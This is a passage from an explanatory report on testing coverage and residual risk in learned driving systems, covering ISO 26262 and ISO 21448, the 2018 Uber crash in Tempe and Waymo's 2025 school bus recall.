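# Testing coverage and residual risk in learned driving systems

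## What a learned driving system is and what testing it can mean

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human driver watching. Robotaxis are its best-known use. One such fleet had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The industry sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, which the International Organization for Standardization repeats in its standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. From level 3 upwards, the system monitors the traffic, although at level 3 a person must still be ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) needs an attentive driver, so it is not an ADS, even though its technology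 is closely related.

Much of what a car must recognise is hard to capture in written rules. Nobody has produced a complete rule for deciding whether a patch of pixels shows a pedestrian, so developers train software on examples instead. A learned component is a part of the system, such as object recognition, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules. It is usually a neural network, a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the errors on the examples are small. The developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but they do not write the resulting behaviour and cannot simply read it off the parameters.

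Developers test learned driving systems over enormous simulated and real distances, but the cars still meet situations that no test contained. Car software had gaps in testing before it used learning, so this section first describes how the parts of a learned system fit together, to show what learning changes.

### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and motion sensors supply raw data. A localisation module matches these data to a stored map to work out where the car is. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with types, positions and speeds, and marks the area where the car can drive. Prediction estimates each object's path over the next several seconds. Planning selects a trajectory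 for the car, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Suppose a cyclist is riding near the kerb towards a parked van. In a modular driving system, the perception module should report a cyclist, the prediction module should forecast that the cyclist will swing around the van, and the planning module should slow the car to leave room. If perception reports a stationary object instead, prediction will forecast no movement, and even a faultless planner will base its plan on that wrong forecast. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists this propagation of errors among the main weaknesses of modular designs. The strength of modular designs is that engineers can inspect, improve or replace one module at a time.

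Learned components can sit anywhere in the chain. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, mention perception and planning as typical places. An end-to-end design trains the entire path from sensor data to driving as a whole. In the narrowest version, a single network receives camera images and outputs steering and acceleration commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez treat version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as the turning point because it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network.

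They also describe how developers commonly train such a network. It first learns to imitate recorded human driving, so it drives competently in common traffic but poorly where the recordings are sparse. In a second phase, reinforcement learning, the network drives through rare or dangerous situations, many of them simulated, and a training program rewards safe outcomes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains a further weakness of imitation. Once the car drifts away from what a human driver would have done, it reaches positions that are rare in the training data, where it is more likely to make another error, and the errors compound. A test that only compares the network's output with a recorded drive can miss this, because the recording doesn't include the situations that the network's own errors would lead to. Closed-loop tests can reveal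 the compounding errors because each action changes what happens next.

The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely. Guan and colleagues also apply it to systems that contain object lists or maps of occupied space, provided developers train these parts together to improve the final driving plan. Waymo places itself between the two designs. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the system's components exchange both learned codes (strings of numbers without a fixed human meaning) and explicit objects and road elements, and are all trained together. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory. The company's 2026 account adds that this layer also uses AI, although the limits it enforces are physical constraints and traffic laws.

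Developers disagree about which design is safer. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president at Waymo, which sells a rival design, warned against competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems because even the best models still hallucinate. Nebot and Berrio Perez read the early operating evidence more favourably and expect large end-to-end models to handle rare situations better than hand-built chains. Testers can use explicit intermediate results to check whether perception reported a cyclist, but if a network maps pixels directly to steering, they can inspect only the final manoeuvre. Good scores for a single module can also mislead, since Guan and colleagues note that the usual measures of object detection are only weakly related to planning.

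### Situations, tests and risk

Developers limit an ADS to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions (roads, speeds, weather, places) in which they design it to drive. An ODD might be the surface streets of one city, by day and night, without snow. A scenario describes a stretch of traffic within the ODD over time. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels of detail. A functional scenario is a phrase in ordinary language, such as "a car cuts in from the right". An abstract scenario puts the phrase into a form that a computer can process. A logical scenario adds ranges for the parameters, such as a gap of 5 to 40 metres and a speed difference of 0 to 10 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes exact values, such as 12 metres and 4 metres per second, and is the only kind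 that can be run.

The operational profile gives the probability of each situation occurring in real use, which an ODD does not specify. Whether testers need it depends on the purpose of the test. Debug testing looks for failures, so engineers pick difficult scenarios and need not consider how common they are. Acceptance testing estimates how the system will perform in service, so the tester must draw test cases from the operational profile or weight the results by it. Chosen scenarios are generally suited to debugging and miles driven in ordinary traffic to acceptance testing, but Zhao and colleagues caution that random driving also uncovers faults, sometimes more usefully than chosen scenarios do, and that chosen scenarios can support an estimate if the tester knows their real frequencies.

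Coverage is the share of a defined set (code, scenarios, parameter ranges) that tests have exercised. For ordinary programs, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, defines branch coverage as the percentage of a program's branches that a test executes. An if-statement has two branches, one for when its condition is true and one for when it is false. Scenario coverage applies the same idea to traffic, but even complete coverage does not measure the remaining risk.

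Such a figure begins with the failure rate, the frequency of a chosen bad event (crash, injury, death) per mile, hour or scenario. Zhao and colleagues define the version per scenario as

θ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x runs over all concrete scenarios in the ODD. I(x) equals 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the operational profile. θ is the total probability of all the scenarios in which the system fails. A scenario that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to θ, even if the system is certain to fail in it. Zhao and colleagues illustrate why this matters for debugging with E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems. Over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing one lowers the failure rate a thousandth as much as repairing a fault that appears every five years.

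Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and residual risk is what remains after developers have applied their safety measures. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) separates the risk in a single scenario from the average risk that a system brings to society, such as its rate of fatal accidents. A car may handle one junction badly and still have a low average risk. A safety case is the developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the residual risk is acceptable for a stated use.

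### A faulty door lock and a man with a sheet of plywood

An invented example shows how an ordinary software fault behaves. The specification for a door-lock controller requires the doors to stay locked whenever the car moves faster than 5 km/h. The programmer writes code that locks the doors if the speed is above 5 and releases them otherwise. But the speed sensor reports reverse motion as a negative number. When the car backs out of a driveway at 8 km/h, the controller receives −8, which is less than 5, and releases the doors.

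This is a software fault, a mistake in the code or design that makes the system depart from its specification. The behaviour is wrong because it violates that specification. An engineer can reverse the car at 8 km/h, observe the same result every time, and trace the value to a single line of code. The engineer can then change the code to ignore the minus sign, repeat the test, and check which other parts of the program use that line. Full branch coverage would not have been enough to reveal the fault, because one test at 3 km/h and one at 20 km/h, both driving forwards, exercise both branches and pass.

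Faults in real software are often harder to find. Some depend on the exact timing of several processes and disappear when an engineer looks for them, and a tester may never encounter a 5,000-year bug. But once somebody has found the faulty line, it is usually clear how it caused the symptom and how to repair it.

The next example, also invented, is a learned component, a camera network that classifies whatever is near the road as pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or background. On a wet evening a man crosses the street carrying a white sheet of plywood. The network labels him as background, with a score of 0.97, and the car does not brake.

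Everybody agrees afterwards that the man carrying plywood was a pedestrian. However, no document defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and no such definition could have been complete. The training examples served as the specification, and none of them showed a person carrying plywood. Playing the recorded images back will normally reproduce the wrong label, so the error is repeatable in that narrow sense. Its extent is much harder to establish. The system might have produced the right label if the board had been grey or one step further to the left. Patel and colleagues list such inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs among the inherent limitations of learned systems, along with unpredictable reactions to new events. The error therefore covers an irregular region of possible images with unknown borders, rather than sitting in one line of code, and a tester who has found one point in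 the region cannot tell how large the rest is.

The score of 0.97 is also suspect, because it is not a measured 97% chance that the label is correct. A classifier of this common type converts its internal values into numbers that add up to one across its categories, and it does so for any image, including images unlike all its training data. A planner that acts on high scores therefore gets no warning when an unfamiliar image receives one.

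Suppose the engineers collect 2,000 pictures of people carrying boards and retrain the network. The errors with boards disappear, but retraining has also changed the parameters that all four categories share. The new version labels a few white billboards as pedestrians, and cars begin to brake in front of them. Engineers call it a regression when behaviour that was acceptable in one software version becomes worse in the next. Ordinary software has regressions too, but an engineer can often show which functions a change can affect. Retraining can change every output of the network, so a test that the old version passed is no longer firm evidence about the new one. Waymo says it follows each round of retraining with validation in simulation and a further safety review.

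People can also exploit the irregular borders. An adversarial input is something a person deliberately places in the system's surroundings or sensor signals to make it err. Someone looking for inputs that make the system fail can create them instead of waiting for a chance event, such as a man with plywood appearing on a wet evening.

### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Car makers apply different standards to the door lock and the plywood. ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Some malfunctions are random hardware failures, such as a worn-out circuit. Others are systematic, meaning they come from a mistake in development, as with the door lock. Developers assign each safety requirement an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. They then follow a V-shaped process, in which they refine the requirements into a design and then code on the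 way down, and test each stage against the requirements on the opposite side on the way up.

All of this assumes that the intended function is itself safe. In the plywood case, nothing broke and the computer executed every instruction correctly. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a similar gap. Its example is a perception module rated QM (quality management), a rating outside the four integrity levels. The module can miss objects and create a hazard even when the hardware works perfectly. The next edition of ISO 26262 seems unlikely to close this gap, because the working draft for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* still excludes from its scope the nominal performance of these systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken.

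ISO 21448 covers the excluded hazards, those that arise although nothing is broken, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. These hazards come from functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in the specification or in the system's performance that lead to hazardous behaviour in certain situations. ISO's examples include an uncommon road sign that developers left out of the specification and the limited range of a sensor. An insufficiency can have no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In another of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The poor recognition is the insufficiency, and the circumstance that led to the mistake is the triggering condition.

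The border between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but keeps the two apart because they call for different remedies. Neither standard focuses on deliberate attacks on a vehicle's security, which ISO assigns to a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios within the ODD by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel and colleagues number the resulting areas as follows.

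| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Before the wet evening, the case of the man with the plywood was in area 3. The incident moved it to area 2, where engineers could work on it, and a successful repair would move it to area 1. The white billboards were harmless under the old version, but retraining moved them into area 3, and nobody knew they were a hazard until the first car braked. For a learned component, then, the classification of scenarios into the four areas holds for only one version of the software.

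Betschinske and colleagues summarise what the standard requires. Developers specify the function, identify hazardous behaviour, and set an acceptance criterion for the residual risk. They search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and modify the design where necessary. Then they test the known hazardous scenarios and, separately, look for unknown ones through exploratory drives and long-term fleet tests. After release, they must keep monitoring the vehicles.

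An acceptance criterion can be a numerical limit. In an annex to the standard, the limit for unintended braking is based on the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, B = M / A, where M is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The braking system should brake without cause at most once in that distance, and a safety factor can make the limit stricter. Calculating the test miles needed to check such a criterion is a separate statistical problem.

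ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. It treats re-training, re-validation and re-approval as connected steps. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would bring the residual risk to an acceptably low level, because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that its residual risk is acceptably low.

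### How much of the difficulty comes from learning

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that machine learning is what makes these systems hard to test. The researchers, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon, are responding to the safety researcher Philip Koopman's slogan that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped process described above. They think the open world was a large part of what broke it.

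Nolte and colleagues trace risk to several sources of uncertainty. Developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet, or predict for long how road users will react to each other. Every sensor has noise and a limited field of view. The car also has many interacting components, and studying any one of them does not reveal how they behave together. A system built entirely from hand-written rules would face the same problems. It would also need a definition of safe behaviour and a way to measure it, and Nolte and colleagues regard both as unsettled for any implementation.

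In a hypothetical case, a car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The car keeps its speed and cannot stop in time. The underlying insufficiency is that the specification omitted hidden areas that might contain people. At this stage of the analysis, it does not matter whether the planner is a neural network or a list of rules. Nolte and colleagues therefore recommend a behaviour-based analysis. Engineers first determine what the vehicle must do in its ODD and which behaviour would be dangerous there, and only then ask whether a broken part, a weak sensor or a learned component could cause that behaviour.

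Some difficulties are still specific to learning, according to Nolte and colleagues. Engineers cannot follow how the parameters of a large network interact, so inspecting its structure, a standard method for conventional designs, reveals little. The nonlinearity that makes networks powerful also means that slight changes in the input can alter the output considerably. Safety depends on properties of data sets, such as their labels and how well they represent the ODD. Nolte and colleagues say that further research is needed to connect measures of a network's accuracy with the safety of the car.

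The position paper uses an invented case and does not measure what share of actual failures comes from each source. Its reasoning about specifications is convincing, because hand-written rules for recognising pedestrians could have missed the man with the plywood just as easily if their programmers had not thought of him. It is arguably less reassuring about repairs. A programmer who has forgotten hidden pedestrians can add a rule that slows the car beside parked vehicles, and a colleague can read the rule. For a learned planner, the paper instead requires the training data to contain labelled hidden areas. An engineer can verify that the labels are there, but needs further tests to find out whether the retrained car slows down.

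## The Tempe crash of 2018: a pedestrian the system kept reclassifying

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any marked crossing. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental ADS, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

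Like the invented man with the plywood, Herzberg was a pedestrian whom the software never classified as one. In her case, investigators could trace how the error affected the rest of the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from data that Uber supplied. It published the results in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in the more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

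### How the software forecast movement

The car carried a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their data to detect and track objects, and labelled each one a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", meaning unknown. It then forecast each object's path from a goal and a tracking history.

An object's goal depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had already located it. A single position gives neither speed nor direction, so an object could appear stationary even after the sensors had followed it for several seconds.

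The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing elsewhere. It could still predict a pedestrian's path from their observed movement, but only while it continuously detected them as a pedestrian.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path forecast; not in the car's way |
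| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; no history available |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; history lost |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change; along the left lane when the label persists |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; history lost |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around |
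| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; warning sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | Operator starts steering |
| 0 | | Impact at 39 mph |

Herzberg was walking from left to right as seen from the car. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software forecast that she would either stay where she was or move along the left lane with the traffic. Neither would have put her in the car's path. When she began to enter the car's lane, the software planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but within 0.3 seconds that was no longer possible.

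Uber defined an emergency as any situation where the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, in which a car at 43 mph travels about 19 metres. Uber called this delay action suppression. The experimental system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. However, the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

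After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact. The car lost some speed in the last seconds because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

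The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation, so the crash is a case of functional insufficiency.

### Whether ordinary testing would have exposed the causes

The unstable labels came from the perception software. The NTSB did not publish how Uber's classifier worked, but if it was a learned component, as is usual for this task, a code review would have found no faulty line. A unit test, which checks one small piece of software in isolation, could have shown whether the classifier correctly labelled a person with a bicycle, but it would have revealed the instability only if the tester supplied a sequence of sensor data and counted how often the label changed. Test drives had probably produced many such changes already, but a car can pass a wrongly labelled object without incident, so the drive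 looks successful unless somebody examines the recordings. Counting label changes in existing recordings would have been more useful than driving more test miles.

The design assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crossings. A code reviewer would have found that the program matched the design, and unit tests written from the design would have passed, so finding the gap required questioning the design itself. On the System Safety mailing list, in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a contributor who signed as PBL argued that hazard identification would surely have revealed that the object categories were inappropriate.

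Uber knew that people crossed in such places. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for these pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them during automated driving. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if each run was a full loop of 11.2 miles. Test driving had therefore exposed the situation, but Uber had not required the software to handle it. Successful encounters may have hidden this gap, since the software could predict a crossing path for a pedestrian whose label stayed constant. Herzberg's label kept changing, so the software had neither a suitable goal nor a usable history from which to predict her path.

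This failure would have been hard to predict from the fleet's crash record. Uber's records for September 2016 to March 2018 listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in none of them had an Uber car hit a person. In 33, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two, a pedestrian damaged a stationary Uber car. In the other two, Uber's cars hit objects: one hit a bent bollard, and one hit a parked car after the operator had taken over. But the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* reports that five days before Herzberg's death, an Uber manager wrote to executives that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". He blamed both the technology and the operators, so his count may include crashes under manual control that Uber's list of 37 leaves out.

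Code review was most likely to catch the rules that made the system fail to act when it was uncertain. Discarding an object's history when its label changed, delaying the brakes, and not braking when that would only soften an impact were all deliberate choices that a reviewer could have read and challenged. But a reviewer who only checked whether the code followed the design would have approved them. A simple unit test could also have exposed the lost history. The tester would give the prediction software an object moving steadily across the road, change its label every few tenths of a second, and check whether the software still predicted that the object would cross. The test needs no photographs or neural network, but the tester would have to suspect that labels might change.

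The braking limits could have been checked in the same way. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, a car at a steady speed needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car could not have reached full braking in time even without the delay. More test miles were a poor way to discover this, because an attentive operator would normally take over before the software finished its emergency procedure.

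Uber had arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so its results are probably optimistic. Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also repeated the situation on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In Volvo's simulation, emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency, so much of the difference in outcome seems to come from how each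 system responded after recognising it.

Code reviews and unit tests don't check whether the operator is watching the road. More test miles may have made inattention worse, since research cited by the NTSB shows that people detect failures less reliably when a system seldom fails. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the final trip, she looked down toward where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

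Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and it had no safety manager dedicated to assessing the risk of road tests. Even its infrequent checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Regular checks would have shown that the company could not rely on operators to intervene.

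The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Green disputes that ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He accepts the NTSB's account of how routine laps reduce a driver's vigilance, but finds it inexplicable that the agency then made the operator the main cause. His objection is persuasive as a criticism of the design, because Uber restricted automatic braking assuming the operator would intervene, and so needed evidence that its operators were paying attention.

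### Uber's changes and the re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two employees and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command took priority.

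Uber's new software kept an object's history when its label changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could change from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach 7 m/s² from 1.4 to 0.35 seconds. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, an internal audit recommended that Uber consistently require software to pass offline tests and a formal set of track tests before it was used on the road.

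The NTSB asked Uber to assess these changes, so Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. The car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

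The result shows that the new version could handle a recorded case that Uber's engineers already knew about. The version also contained other changes, as the NTSB notes, so the run can't show how much each repair contributed. Because the software now recognised Herzberg early, the run also provides little evidence about whether the retained history would have produced a good forecast if her label had kept changing. A more direct test would replay the crash with the old, unstable labels and change only the prediction rules.

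Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. That evidence came from driving at up to 25 mph, but the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph, so the repair could still have caused unnecessary hard braking at higher speeds.

### Perception since 2018

Newer systems have more ways to track an object whose identity is uncertain. In December 2025, Waymo described a learned component in its cars that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. The component's output includes learned codes that can carry more information than a single label. The component still divides a scene into dozens of individual objects, such as pedestrians and traffic cones, as Understanding AI explains in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

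Another approach, 3D occupancy prediction, divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which are occupied and by what. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) credits it with preserving more of an object's shape than the usual boxes do. A person pushing a bicycle could then register as an obstacle of a certain shape even if the label was wrong. But *LOC* (2025) points out that developers typically train such methods on a fixed set of classes, which leaves them unable to handle unknown ones. Recognition was also unstable in a later crash described in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). A robotaxi's software lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, and never regained a lasting classification.

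Better perception makes such episodes rarer, but a car still needs a safe response while its software is reclassifying an object. It can keep using the object's measured movement and slow down, or discard that movement and wait, as Uber's software did. In Uber's system, the response followed rules that an engineer could read, but in the end-to-end systems that Axios reports Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing, a network learns the response during training.

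## The school bus recall of 2025: a software change and a repair under review

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which brought out behaviour the company had not seen in earlier versions. By Waymo's account, this was a regression, whereas the Tempe crash involved a kind of crossing that Uber had never designed its software to handle. Waymo repaired the software in November 2025, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses, and a year later the US regulator was still examining whether the repair had been adequate.

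When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a hinged stop sign called a stop arm. All 50 states require drivers to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

### A new forecast and an old rule

A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must explain the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its ADS to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release kept this feature but changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car yielding to a school bus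 as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The existing feature then made the car drive on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The rule and the new prediction method are each reasonable on their own. A car that blocks a city bus trying to pull out should move, and the new method could be more accurate than the old one over all traffic, for instance because it recognises sooner when city buses are about to leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule applies whenever the software puts the chance that a bus is about to drive off above 50%. For a typical school bus at a stop, the old method gives 30% and the new one 60%. With the new method, the unchanged rule therefore applies to a school bus that is waiting for children.

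Waymo did not say in the recall report which of these parts were learned. In December 2025 the company described the main components of its technology as trained together, so the new prediction method was probably learned. The feature for priority vehicles, called a "rule" here only for convenience, could be hand-written, a learned preference or a mixture. A hand-written prediction method could have triggered the same rule, which fits the argument of Nolte and colleagues that much of the difficulty does not come from learning. If the new method came from retraining, though, its side effects would have been harder to find.

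It is also unclear why the onboard layer that checks trajectories against traffic laws did not stop the cars. The recall report does not mention this layer. The layer may have worked differently in 2025, or its version of the law may have allowed a car to set off again after stopping.

The cars worked as designed, but their software wrongly put keeping out of a school bus's way ahead of staying stopped for it. Waymo's repair removed that priority for buses with active signals.

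### From the first event to the recall

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the software release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the behaviour |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the cause and develop a repair |
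| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to deploy a hotfix, a repair outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected cars in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |

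The recall came after the repair because Waymo owned every affected car and could update them all itself, without notifying other owners or calling cars into a workshop. The filing documented the defect and how Waymo had fixed it, which gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) summarises the media report from Atlanta that led the agency to open its investigation. On 22 September, a Waymo car without a safety operator came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It halted, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side. On the way it passed close to students who were getting off. The date matches Waymo's first known event, but Waymo gave no location for that event and described a car that slowed to 5 mph, so the two may be different. NHTSA knew of only this case when it opened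 the investigation, but reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very likely produced others.

Waymo found the first event by monitoring its fleet, and its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed school buses with extended stop arms. They could not have found it by watching for crashes, because none occurred. Much of the public evidence comes from the Austin Independent School District in Texas, which had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. A district without cameras would have had little chance of noticing the same behaviour.

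### Testing a change that takes effect somewhere else

Regression testing means running a new software version through tests that earlier versions passed. Engineers commonly save time by repeating only the tests that exercise the code they changed. That would have been risky here, because the new predictions took effect through an existing rule. The rule would have behaved as before if the engineers had tested it alone with the old predictions. Testing only the prediction method would have meant comparing its forecasts with what road users did next. Stopped school buses are a small part of traffic, so the average forecast could have improved even if a few forecasts about them got worse.

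To expose the regression, a test would have to run both parts together in a closed loop and continue after the car had stopped. Many cars in this case slowed or halted correctly and then set off too early, so a test that ended with the car at rest would have recorded a success. The tester would also have to count setting off too early as a failure in itself. The August release would have passed a test scored by collisions, just as it went months in real traffic without one.

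The recall report does not describe the tests that Waymo ran on the release. Waymo may have had no suitable school bus scenario, or it may have had several that did not trigger the error, which appeared only "in certain circumstances". The error could depend on other priority vehicles nearby or on the direction from which the car approached, so the logical scenario behind such a test has many parameters to vary. Any road tests in the weeks before 20 August would also have fallen largely in the school holidays, when the operational profile contains few school buses. This timing may help explain why the first known event came only after the broad deployment in September, though that is conjecture.

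As a precaution, engineers can write down a condition for the whole car, such as "never pass a school bus while its stop arm is out", and check every simulated and recorded drive against it whenever any component changes. The check would flag a violation whether it came from the predictions, the rule or something else, so engineers would not need to foresee how two components will interact. The check needs reliable information about the stop arm. In simulation the tester knows the arm's position exactly, but on recorded drives the check may repeat the car's own perception errors unless people label the recordings.

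### Incidents after the repair

On 20 November 2025, three days after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, the Austin school district sent the company a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). The district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working and demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

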